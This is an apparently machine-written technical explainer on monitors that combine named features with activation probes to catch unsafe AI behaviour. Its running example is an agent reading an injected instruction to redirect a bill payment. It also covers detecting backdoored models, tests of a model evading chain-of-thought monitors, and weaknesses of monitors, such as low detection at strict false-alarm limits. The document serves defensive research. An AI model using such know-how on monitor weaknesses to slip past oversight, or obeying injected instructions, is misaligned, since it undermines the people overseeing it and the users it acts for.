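# Combining interpretable features with learned representations to monitor AI systems

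## The two kinds of signal a monitor can use

A monitor scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal state and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. AI companies run monitors on deployed language models to catch harmful requests, attacks hidden in documents, and unsafe actions by the models. A monitor can base its score on two kinds of signal, interpretable features and dense activations. An interpretable feature is an input with a name and a meaning that a person can check, such as the length of an email or the name of the tool an AI agent has just called. Dense activations are the thousands of unnamed numbers that a language model computes internally for every word it processes. A hybrid monitor uses both kinds of signal to make or explain its decisions. Whether it detects unsafe behaviour better than a monitor that uses only one kind is an open question, and much of the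 evidence comes from preprints from 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI monitors its models partly through their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the new model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, but the company took it as a reason to develop auditing methods that use more than the chain of thought.

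### An agent reads an injected instruction

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to pay a bill. The agent calls a tool to open the bill's file, and the tool returns text, called the tool result. An attacker has planted a few lines in it telling the agent to send money to a different account. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent and only leaves text where the agent will read it. The agent may ignore the planted lines and pay the bill, or it may obey them. After the tool result arrives and before the agent takes its next step, a monitor has to score the risk that the agent will obey.

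Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, built monitors for this moment. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and worked through tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel service. Gao planned ten attempts at each test case because a language model's output is partly random, so the agent can obey an injection in one attempt and ignore it in the next. In 31 of the 82 test cases that reached the monitoring point, the agent obeyed the injection in some attempts and ignored it in others.

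Predicting whether an agent will obey an injection is a different task from detecting the injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found that six open models carried out the attacker's task in only 9 to 30% of runs with one common attack format. Most alarms from even a perfect detector of injected text would therefore come when the agent had done nothing wrong. Exposure and obedience also leave different traces inside the model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five ways of reading a model's internals, each on two models. PIShield, a detector trained to recognise injected text, was better at separating failed injections from harmless inputs than at separating successful ones, while a probe trained on agents' exposure to injections was better with successful ones. Many published monitors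 are trained on labels that mark only exposure, so their results do not necessarily show how well they would predict what the agent will do.

### Scoring a monitor

Whatever signals it uses, a monitor gives each case a number, and its quality depends on how well those numbers separate unsafe cases from safe ones. Take ten tool results with injections, five that the agent obeys (unsafe) and five that it ignores (safe). Two invented monitors rank them from the highest score to the lowest:

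| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Monitor B | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a monitor scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one, with ties counting half. Five unsafe and five safe cases make 25 pairs. Both monitors score the unsafe case higher in 20 of them, so both have an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

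But an operator has to pick a threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe cases that set off the alarm, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe cases that do. TPR at a fixed FPR is the share of unsafe cases caught when the threshold is set to allow that FPR. If the operator tolerates no false alarms, monitor A catches none of the five unsafe cases, because it ranks a safe case highest, while monitor B catches three. If the operator tolerates one false alarm among the five safe cases, an FPR of 20%, monitor A catches all five unsafe cases and monitor B still catches three.

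Real limits on false alarms are tighter than that, and a monitor with a high AUROC can be useless within them. In Gao's experiment, a monitor that averaged the agent's activations over the whole prompt reached an AUROC of 0.92 across single attempts. At a threshold fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. (The sample was slightly below the minimum of 40 such cases that Gao had set before the test.) McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained monitors to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm. At an FPR of 1%, their best activation monitor caught 43% of those conversations, and their best language-model monitor caught 55%.

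### Features that people write down in advance

The four kinds of interpretable features are text and metadata features, written questions, hand-designed measurements of the model's internals, and sparse autoencoder features. People choose the first three kinds before they see how a monitor performs.

Text and metadata features come straight from the transcript. In the bill example they might include how often the word "ignore" occurs in the tool result, which tool the agent called, and how long the result is. Gao used the names of the tool and the simulated application, together with TF-IDF, a standard weighting that gives a high value to words or strings of characters that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers: the step in the conversation, the counts of messages and of tool results so far, whether the latest message is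 a tool result, and the lengths of the prompt, of the latest tool result and of all tool results together. None of these depends on what the text says, yet the classifier detected exposure to an injection with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the usual test. It scored this well because AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and make tool results longer. When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. This flaw is easy to find because the features have names, and a step number is clearly not evidence of an attack.

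To turn a judgement into a feature, we can ask a language model a yes-or-no question and use the probability of "yes" as the feature's value. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) asked a model whether a passage contained violence. For the agent in the running example, Gao gave the visible history to a second, 14-billion-parameter model and used three prompts to ask for a forecast of what the agent would do. Text features, metadata and questions to an outside model all rely on the visible transcript and are together called "observable features".

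A researcher can also ask the agent's own model the question, which requires more access. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, inserted a first-person question with options A and B at the start of the model's reasoning and measured the probability of each letter. They asked every question twice, with the options swapped, and averaged the answers to cancel any preference for one letter. One of the most informative of their 128 statements was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond". On Qwen3-8B, the answer to that statement alone predicted exposure with an AUROC of 0.947. Each question requires extra computation, which matters for a monitor that must check every tool result.

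Hand-designed measurements of a model's internals are based on a theory about what a failure looks like inside the model. For example, a failure might show up as uncertainty. Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token. The entropy of that distribution, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how spread out the probabilities are. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% give about 0.08 bits. *TriLens* (2026) applies this formula inside the model as well as at its output to detect false statements. It uses the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities with the model's own output machinery.

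Attention is another candidate, and it fits the bill example closely. As a model prepares its next token, each of its attention heads spreads a fixed total of weight over the earlier tokens, and the weights determine how much each token contributes. *Attention Tracker* (2024) describes a "distraction effect": under an injection, certain heads shift their weight from the user's instruction to the attacker's. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, write the resulting measurement, the focus score of one head, as

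FS = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D)),

where A(I) is the attention on the user's instruction and A(D) the attention on the tool result. If a head puts 0.30 of its weight on "pay my bill" and 0.10 on the file, the score is 0.75. If the planted lines reverse those weights, it drops to 0.25. The detector averages the score over a small set of heads and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold.

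The evidence for this measurement conflicts. In Gupta and Tembey's comparison of five methods, it was the best at separating obeyed injections from harmless inputs, with AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.887 on the two models. It did much worse on injections that the models ignored (0.691 and 0.636), as a predictor of obedience should. But Kawasaki and Lee found it close to chance on AgentDojo for most of the models they tried. They attribute this to the long, structured tool results in agent tasks, which violate the assumption that lower attention on the instruction signals an attack. Their AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases, but the explanation is plausible because Gupta and Tembey had placed every attack in one fixed template with a marked boundary between the task and the outside text.

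### Activations and the linear probe

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The vectors at one layer therefore form a table with a row for each token and a column for each position in the vector. For a transcript of 2,000 tokens and vectors of 4,000 numbers, the table has eight million cells. A single cell rarely means anything on its own, so many researchers work instead from the linear representation hypothesis. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the idea that a concept such as harmfulness corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors.

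Researchers can find such a direction with a linear probe. The probe multiplies each entry of a vector **h** by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get one score, *z* = **w**·**h** + *b*. The sigmoid function converts *z* into a probability. To train a probe for the bill example, a researcher would run the agent many times, store the vector just before each decision, label each run as obeyed or ignored, and fit the weights by logistic regression. Running the probe adds almost no computation, since the agent has already computed **h**. Dong and colleagues trained linear probes to detect exposure in eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and reached AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, applications and agent instructions absent from the training data. They picked each model's best layer by its score on the same held-out data, which slightly inflates these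 results. The best layer was the 2nd of 32 in one model and the 38th of 78 in another, so the best layer for one model does not indicate which layer to use in another.

Even less training can be enough. Anthropic built detectors for models it had trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. Its researchers used two short texts, one in which an assistant answers yes when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers no, and subtracted one text's vector from the other's. They then measured how far each new prompt's vector lay along the resulting direction. This gave an AUROC of 99.3%, but the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic also warned that the way it planted the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect.

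A transcript has a vector for every token, and pooling reduces these to the single vector or score that a probe needs. A monitor can use only the last token, take the average or maximum over all tokens, or learn a weighted average that favours the informative ones. The right choice depends on the target. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from weighted and unweighted averages and consistently poor results from the last token, probably because the evidence was spread across the whole text. For injections, Dong and colleagues found the strongest signal close to the marker that opens the agent's reply, where the model has read everything and is about to act.

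### Features that a network finds and people name

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that is meant to break activations into parts people can name. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called SAE features, and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Tillman and Mossing trained one on activations from GPT-4o with a dictionary of about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active on a typical token. To build a monitor, they recorded each feature's highest value in a passage, kept the features whose averages differed most between the two classes (1,000 worked well), and fitted a logistic regression to those.

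Naming the features comes last. A person or a language model looks at the passages on which a feature is active and writes a label that fits them. In the bill example, a feature that is active on the planted lines, and on other texts that give orders to an AI assistant, might get the label "instruction addressed to an assistant". That feature isn't hand-crafted, since nobody designed it, but it counts as interpretable as defined here because it has a name and a meaning that a person can check. Anyone can collect more passages that activate the feature and see whether the label holds. This check is weaker than the one for a word count, which is correct by construction, because an SAE label is a guess about a pattern and may cover only part of it.

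### Three claims for hybrid monitors

People who propose hybrid monitors make three separate claims for them, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The boldest claim for combining the two signals is that the combination catches more unsafe cases than either signal alone, with the same number of false alarms. This can be true only if each signal gives the monitor information it could not get from the other. Researchers can measure this with conditional probing, which tests what activations add to a predictor that already has the named features. McKenzie and colleagues saw a gain even when they paired their probe with a language model that was a weaker monitor than the probe, and they concluded that the two made different kinds of errors.

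Combining the two kinds of signal can save computation even if it does not improve detection. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a medium-sized language model that does the same job. In a cascade, an operator runs the probe on every tool result and uses the written questions, which take more computation, only for uncertain cases. Stacking, in which a small model combines the scores of separate monitors, saves no computation if every monitor runs on every case.

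The remaining claim is that a hybrid can give readable reasons. A bare probe would give the reviewer of the bill payment only a risk score of 0.93. A monitor with named features could also report that the tool result contains an order addressed to the assistant and that the payment goes to an account the user never mentioned. The reviewer could check both statements in seconds. Anthropic similarly hoped that detectors built on dictionary features might be more interpretable. But in a hybrid, the activations may also affect the decision through a sidechannel, a route that bypasses the named features. The reasons shown to the reviewer can then be true of the transcript without being what triggered the alarm.

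## Deciding whether a second signal can help

Adding a second signal takes labelled data and engineering work, and some signals need extra computation every time the monitor runs. Before building a hybrid monitor, a researcher can estimate whether the second signal would add anything the first lacks.

### The information limit

A language model computes its activations from the text it reads. Let O be all of that text (the system prompt, the user's request and every tool result so far), A the activations, and Y whether the agent goes on to obey an injection. With fixed weights the model is a function *f*, and A = *f*(O). Gao states the consequence as

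I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. It is zero because O determines A. Anyone with the text and the weights can run the model and apply an alarm rule *h* to the activations, so any such rule is also a rule on the text, *h*(*f*(O)). A text monitor with unlimited data and computation could therefore do at least as well as a probe.

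The limit also applies to probes. If an agent has exactly the same history in two attempts, its activations also match, so a probe gives both attempts the same score even if the agent then obeys in only one. A probe can therefore at most estimate the probability that the agent will obey.

McKenzie and colleagues left open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from activations. In principle, there are no such states if the monitor has the model's full input. But real monitors fall short of this ideal in several ways, and activations could help with each.

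One reason a second signal can help is that named features omit information. The seven numbers that Kale and Vishwanath used contain no words, so their classifier can't distinguish two tool results of the same length at the same step. The agent's activations for those two results differ, and the difference may predict what the agent will do.

A monitor that has the full text may still lack the computation to use all the information in it. In an example from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020), an encrypted message and its decrypted version carry the same information about the topic, but a simple classifier can use only the decrypted one. The paper defines V-information as the information that a restricted family of predictors, V, can extract. Processing the input can increase V-information, although it can never increase ordinary mutual information.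 *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a more everyday example. Embeddings, the vectors a network computes for a text, are easier to learn from than n-grams, which are short runs of words, even though the embeddings contain nothing that the text lacks.

Labelled data is usually scarce. A TF-IDF classifier trained on a few hundred agent runs would have to learn from those runs that "transfer the funds" and "send the money" mean much the same. The agent's model has already learned this from far more text, and a probe on its activations can use that knowledge without having to learn it from the labelled runs.

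A gain from activations is always relative to a particular baseline. Gao calls a gain over a competitive monitor with the same visible information at the same moment "restricted predictive value". A better text monitor might later remove this gain. The gain is also not evidence that the model has a hidden intention.

### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. For a monitor, the baseline B is the vector of named features, and the representation φ(X) is the vector of activations for the input X. The researcher trains two probes on the same labels, one on B followed by zeros, [B; 0], and the other on B followed by the activations, [B; φ(X)]. The zeros are only placeholders, so training the first probe on B alone works equally well.

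The researcher then compares the probes' cross-entropy on held-out cases. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probe that always answers 50% scores 1 bit, one that gives the correct label 90% every time scores about 0.15 bits, and a perfect one scores 0. The conditional gain is

CE([B; 0]) − CE([B; φ(X)]).

With real data, adding activations can produce a negative gain, even though in theory the second probe could always match the first by putting zero weight on them. Activations add thousands of inputs, and a probe trained on few cases may fit noise in those inputs and do worse on new cases. A negative estimate therefore doesn't prove that the activations contain nothing useful.

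A more common method is to train one probe on B and another on φ(X), then subtract their scores. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. In a hypothetical set of 100 tool results with injections, 80 are plain and 20 are disguised, and the agent obeys half of each kind. A named feature perfectly predicts whether the agent obeys the plain injections but provides no information about the disguised ones. The activations perfectly predict the outcome for the disguised injections but provide no information about the plain ones. When a probe has no evidence about a case, it predicts a 50% chance that the agent obeys.

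| Inputs to the probe | Plain injections (80) | Disguised injections (20) | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named feature | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.2 bits |
| Activations | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.8 bits |
| Both | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Conditional probing shows that adding the activations to the named feature gains 0.2 bits, which is all the uncertainty that the named feature left. A researcher who compared the two signals separately might drop the activations, because on their own they look 0.6 bits worse than the named feature.

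Equal scores from two probes are just as ambiguous, because the probes may duplicate each other or each may catch what the other misses. With enough data, comparing the probes separately can miss a gain from combining them but can't falsely indicate one, because the combined probe could always give B no weight and do as well as the activations alone.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes published comparisons of probes with text-only monitors as mixed. Probes matched or beat text monitors at predicting from a model's chain of thought whether its answer would be safe, and at detecting strategic dishonesty, in which a model lies in response to an unsafe request. But methods that use a model's internals did not make an AI agent better at auditing other models. Results like the first two help an operator who can run only one monitor, but they don't settle whether running both would be better.

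Conditioning on a baseline can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and colleagues tried to predict words' parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings. Probed on its own, the lower layer gave 0.20 bits more information than the embeddings, and the upper layer gave 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so half of the gap between the layers came from information that the embeddings already had. For sentiment, conditioning made almost no difference. A researcher who wants to pair a probe with text features should still choose the layer by its conditional gain, because the layer that works best alone may mostly repeat information in the text features.

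### How much two scores gain from each other

Conditional probing requires a trained combination of the two signals. A formula from medical statistics predicts the gain from combining two scores using only the accuracy of each score and the correlation between them. Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, studied the formula for pairs of blood tests, and it applies equally well to a text monitor and a probe.

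The two monitors give each case the scores *s*1 and *s*2, both scaled so that safe cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We assume that the scores are normally distributed, that unsafe cases have means d1 and d2 and the same standard deviation, and that the correlation between the scores is ρ within each class.

With a single score, the difference between the scores of a random unsafe case and a random safe one has mean d and variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. To allow an FPR of 1%, the operator sets the threshold at 2.33, which gives a TPR of Φ(d − 2.33).

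McIntosh and Pepe proved in *Combining several screening tests* that no ranking beats ordering cases by their probability of being positive given all the scores. Under the assumptions here, when two scores have ρ = 0, the weighted sum d1·*s*1 + d2·*s*2 gives that same ranking. The sum has a mean of 0 for safe cases and d1² + d2² for unsafe cases, with a standard deviation of √(d1² + d2²) in both classes. Dividing the difference between the means by the standard deviation gives d = √(d1² + d2²) for the combined score.

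If the scores are correlated, first subtract from *s*2 the part that *s*1 predicts, leaving *r* = *s*2 − ρ·*s*1. Within each class *r* is independent of *s*1. It has variance 1 − ρ², and the class means on it are d2 − ρ·d1 apart. The rule for independent scores now applies to *s*1 and *r*:

d² = d1² + (d2 − ρ·d1)²/(1 − ρ²) = (d1² + d2² − 2ρ·d1·d2)/(1 − ρ²).

The AUROC of the combination is again Φ(d/√2). In the middle expression, everything after d1² is the second score's contribution, which is zero when ρ = d2/d1.

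Suppose d1 = 2.0 and d2 = 1.5. Alone, the second score has an AUROC of 0.856 and catches 20% of unsafe cases at an FPR of 1%. Adding it to the first gives these results:

| Monitor | d | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score alone | 2.00 | 0.921 | 37% |
| Both, ρ = 0 | 2.50 | 0.961 | 57% |
| Both, ρ = 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.944 | 47% |
| Both, ρ = 0.5 | 2.08 | 0.929 | 40% |
| Both, ρ = 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.921 | 37% |
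| Both, ρ = 0.9 | 2.12 | 0.933 | 42% |

When the two scores are independent, adding the second raises the AUROC by only 0.04, but the monitor catches 50% more unsafe cases. When their correlation is 0.75, the second score adds nothing, although it is a decent monitor by itself.

The small recovery at 0.9 occurs because, above 0.75, the best combination gives the second score a negative weight, which subtracts noise that the two scores share. Even a feature that predicts nothing can help this way. Suppose a probe has d1 = 2.0 and its score has a correlation of 0.6 with the length of the tool result, among both safe and unsafe results, while length is unrelated to danger (d2 = 0). Correcting the probe for length raises d to 2.5, as much as adding the independent second monitor did. Teaching slides from SISCR (2017), a summer course in clinical statistics, make the same point about medical markers.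 For a monitor, this gain is fragile because it depends on the correlation between length and the probe's score staying the same after deployment.

### Choosing features by their errors

Researchers who rank candidate features by individual accuracy can easily pick the wrong one. For example, suppose two candidates could be added to the first score above, which has d1 = 2.0. One has an AUROC of 0.856 and a correlation of 0.5 with the first score, and adding it raises the TPR at 1% FPR from 37% to 40%. The other has an AUROC of only 0.714 but is uncorrelated with the first score, and adding it raises the TPR to 43%.

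Cancer researchers had this problem with CA-125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer. In *Building multi-marker algorithms for disease prediction*, Pinsky and Zhu (2011) examined a study in which 27 further markers did not improve much on CA-125, though many were good predictors alone. In their model, a marker that is positively correlated with the main one is unlikely to add much even if it predicts well, while a negatively correlated marker always adds something, even if it is weak. In *Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers*, Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2013) also proved that negative correlation helps.

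A feature that is weak on its own adds little, even if its correlation with the first signal is low. Bansal and Pepe started with a marker that had an AUROC of 0.70, about as good as CA-125 two years before symptoms. At an FPR of 5%, this marker detected 18.3% of cancers. Adding an independent marker with an AUROC of 0.60 raised detection to 20.6%, and adding one with an AUROC of 0.70 instead raised it to 27.6%. They called the improvement surprisingly small.

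When a monitor combines many features, even slight correlations between them can reduce how much it detects. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* simulated a panel of 40 markers, each with a TPR of 32% at an FPR of 5%. With the panel's FPR held at 1%, it caught at least 99% of cancers if the markers were independent, 94% if their average correlation was 0.05, and 84% if it was 0.15. A monitor that adds up dozens of word counts or SAE features has the same problem, and those features are often far more strongly correlated than the simulated markers.

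For AI monitors, the best reason to expect a low correlation between two signals is that they come from different sources. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared an activation probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two language models of different sizes that Anthropic had fine-tuned to classify conversations. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts (attempts to get past a model's safeguards), the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the larger text classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's scores did. Adding the probe to the larger classifier also helped more than adding the smaller one. The researchers used the test set to choose how to weight the scores, which inflates the results for every combination, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. The text classifiers have no named features, so this is direct evidence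 for pairing activations with visible text but only indirect evidence for hybrid monitors.

### A cheap pre-test

Before building the full monitor, a researcher can use a modest set of labelled runs and stored activations to check whether a second signal is likely to help. The researcher measures each score's accuracy, the correlation between the scores within each class, and how much adding the second score improves on the first alone in held-out groups.

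A group is a set of cases that share a source, such as all ten attempts at one AgentDojo task. Each group must go entirely into training or entirely into testing. Otherwise a probe can use details specific to tasks in its training data, and its test score will overstate how well it works on new tasks. Every score in the pre-test should come from a model that was not trained on any case from the same group. The next section explains this method, called out-of-fold fitting.

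Each score's AUROC converts to the d in the formula by d = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC). Log-odds are better than probabilities for computing the correlation because their distribution is usually closer to normal. The researcher should compute the correlation separately for safe and unsafe cases. In a mixed sample, two good monitors correlate simply because both give unsafe cases higher scores. If half the cases are unsafe, the independent scores with d1 = 2.0 and d2 = 1.5 have an overall correlation of 0.42, and a researcher who put that number into the formula would wrongly expect a small gain.

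The correlation between the two scores may also differ between the classes. Su and Liu derived the best weighted sum for that case, and *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data* reproduces their result. For two scores with unit variance, the AUROC formula then uses the average of the two correlations. But a weighted sum may not be the best rule in this case. Bansal and Pepe found that a marker highly correlated with the standard one in only one class can be valuable, but that finding such markers takes large samples.

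Even the simple formula is imprecise with small samples. With 40 unsafe cases, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.70. For d1 = 2.0 and d2 = 1.5, the low end of that interval gives a TPR of 48% at 1% FPR, while the high end gives no gain from the second signal. The formula is useful for ruling out pairs that won't help and spotting promising ones, but it can't replace measuring the gain directly.

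The conditional gain is that direct measurement. The researcher trains one model on [B; 0] and another on [B; φ(X)], takes the difference in their cross-entropy on the held-out groups, and resamples whole groups to get a confidence interval. If there are too few cases to train on thousands of activations, the probe's out-of-fold score can replace φ(X). *Testing the incremental predictive accuracy of new markers* (2013) strongly recommends against fitting both models to the same data and testing whether their ROC curves differ, because this test is badly biased when one model contains the other.

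Gao's work on AgentDojo shows how useful such a check can be. On the training cases, using out-of-fold scores with whole groups held out, the observable features reached an AUROC of 0.902 and the last-token activations reached 0.892. If the two scores had been normal and independent within each class, the formula would predict about 0.96 for the pair, but the combination reached only 0.888. The 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observable features alone was −0.034 to 0.004, and in the cases where the agent sometimes obeyed and sometimes didn't, the combination was clearly worse. Gao ran the planned test anyway, and adding the activations did not raise the detection rate at either false-alarm limit.

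## Joining the signals in one monitor

If a pre-test suggests that a second signal would help, the researcher has to decide at what stage to combine the two. Concatenation feeds both sets of features to one classifier. Stacking uses a small second model to combine the scores of separate monitors. A cascade runs the monitor that needs more compute only on cases where the lighter one is uncertain. Most published tests of these designs pair a probe with a text classifier or another probe, so they are indirect evidence for monitors with named features.

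### Concatenation

For the agent in the bill example, each tool result has 30 named features and an activation vector of 4,096 numbers. The researcher joins them end to end into one vector of 4,126 entries and trains a logistic regression on it.

The features have different units, so the first step is to scale them. The length of a tool result may be 3,000 characters, while the probability of "yes" to a written question lies between 0 and 1. Training normally includes a penalty on large weights, which discourages the classifier from fitting noise. A feature with large values can move the score with a tiny weight, so the penalty barely affects it, while a feature with small values needs a larger weight and is penalized more. To correct this, the researcher subtracts each feature's mean over the training cases and divides by its standard deviation, then uses the same means and standard deviations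 to scale new cases. Scaling can give rare yes-or-no features too much influence. If the agent called a certain tool in only 2 of 400 training cases, scaling turns a "yes" into a value of 14, and a call to that tool can then dominate the score on the evidence of two cases.

The two blocks are still treated unequally after scaling. The usual penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. Using the same λ for every entry assumes, before seeing any data, that each entry is equally likely to matter. Under that assumption, 99.3% of the variation in the score should come from the activations and 0.7% from the named features, because there are 4,096 activations and 30 named features.

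A named feature can also get a small weight because the activations duplicate its information. Suppose one feature records whether the tool result contains an order addressed to the assistant, and 100 activation entries are perfect copies of it. Only the sum of these 101 weights affects the score. For a given sum, the penalty on squared weights is smallest when all 101 are equal, so the named feature gets less than 1% of the total. Detection doesn't suffer, but anyone who reads the weights would conclude that the feature hardly matters. Real activations are noisy copies at best, so the split is less even.

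Named features can also go unused when they would have improved detection. With 400 labelled cases and 4,096 activation entries, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training cases perfectly, even with randomly shuffled labels. If the penalty on the weights is weak, the classifier fits every training case using the activations, leaving no errors for the named features to correct. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also shrinks the weights on the 30 named features, which were far less likely to overfit.

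The remedy is to give each block its own penalty and minimise

average cross-entropy + λ_B·‖**w**_B‖² + λ_A·‖**w**_A‖²,

where **w**_B holds the weights on the named features and **w**_A the weights on the activations. Setting λ_A to 137 times λ_B (4,096 divided by 30) gives the two blocks equal expected shares of the score. From that starting point the researcher can try, say, six values of each penalty and keep the pair that does best on held-out groups. If the software allows only one penalty, multiplying the scaled activations by √(λ_B/λ_A), here 0.085, has the same effect.

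Another option is to shrink the activation block before training. In *EnsemHalDet*, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026) trained detectors on the internal states of three vision-language models to predict whether a model's answer to a question about an image was wrong. They had about 3,100 training cases on one benchmark and vectors of roughly 4,000 numbers. Principal component analysis replaces each vector with a smaller set of combinations of its numbers that keep most of the variation. This raised the AUROC of the best single-layer detectors from 0.72–0.78 to 0.82–0.86, but the effect on concatenated features was less consistent.

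Concatenation is worth this trouble because it can use activations that matter only alongside a named feature. Suppose the word "ignore" occurs more often in long tool results, whether or not the agent obeys. Length by itself doesn't predict whether the agent obeys, so training a probe on activations alone wouldn't push it to measure length. A classifier trained on both the activations and the word count can find length in the activations and use it to correct the count. A stacked monitor can't do this, because it receives the probe's final score instead of the activations.

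### Stacking

Stacking a text monitor and a probe takes five steps:

1. Divide the training cases into five folds, keeping every group within a single fold.
2. Train each monitor on four folds and score the fifth, then rotate until every case has a score from a model that never trained on its group. These are the out-of-fold scores.
3. Convert the scores to log-odds and fit a small logistic regression to them, *z* = *a* + *b*1·*s*_text + *b*2·*s*_probe.
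4. Train each monitor once more, on all the training cases.
5. Freeze the monitors and the second model, and set the alarm threshold on separate cases.

Step 2 should include everything the researcher tunes on the training data, including the scaling, the choice of layer and the selection of SAE features. A written question isn't trained on the labels, so it needs no folds unless someone chose its wording by comparing results on the same cases. A team with plenty of labelled data can skip the rotation and reserve some groups for the second model.

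Without out-of-fold scores, the second model can give far too much weight to an overfitted probe. Suppose half the cases are unsafe and each monitor outputs either "unsafe" or "safe". A text monitor with a few features is right on 75% of both training cases and new cases. A probe with thousands of weights is right on 98% of its training cases but only 60% of new ones. If each monitor is equally accurate on safe and unsafe cases, and their errors are independent, the best weight for a monitor with accuracy *q* is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

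| Scores used to fit the second model | Weight on text monitor | Weight on probe | Follows, when they disagree | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-fold | 1.10 | 3.89 | the probe | 60% |
| Out-of-fold | 1.10 | 0.41 | the text monitor | 75% |

The stack fitted to in-fold scores is 15 points less accurate than the text monitor alone. When only the probe outputs "unsafe", this stack estimates the risk at 94%, but the true risk is 33%.

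The stack fitted to out-of-fold scores is no more accurate than the text monitor, but it ranks cases better. It assigns a risk of 82% to cases that both monitors label "unsafe" and 67% to cases that only the text monitor labels "unsafe". An operator with a strict limit on false alarms could set the threshold between those two values.

The second model has only three coefficients, so it can learn from far fewer cases than a concatenated classifier. Stacking also lets a team train the two monitors on different data, for example a probe on synthetic conversations and a text monitor on real ones.

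Miyazato and colleagues compared stacking with concatenation on their three models and two benchmarks. For detectors trained on the outputs of attention heads, stacking had the higher AUROC in all six combinations, by 0.04 to 0.07. For detectors trained on whole layers, the difference was never more than 0.02, and concatenation was slightly ahead in one combination. The test sets had only about 390 and 170 cases, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The paper doesn't report which cases stacking's second model was fitted to. Every detector used internal states, so the comparison didn't include a small set of named features that the activations could outweigh.

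A simple average of the detectors' probabilities came within 0.005 of stacking in every combination. Averaging is therefore a reasonable first attempt when labels are scarce, provided both monitors are good.

Named features can also enter the second model directly. It then has 31 inputs instead of 4,126: the 30 named features and the probe's out-of-fold score. The named features no longer share the model with thousands of activation entries, and each one's contribution to the log-odds is its weight times its value. The probe's score is still a sidechannel, but fitting it after the named features, as a later section explains, limits how much of their contribution is attributed to it instead.

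A stacked monitor weights each signal by how useful it was on the training data. If attackers find a way to lower the probe's scores, the second model still gives them the same weight. Updating the agent's model causes a similar problem without an attacker, because the activations change. The team then has to retrain the probe and refit the second model.

### Cascades

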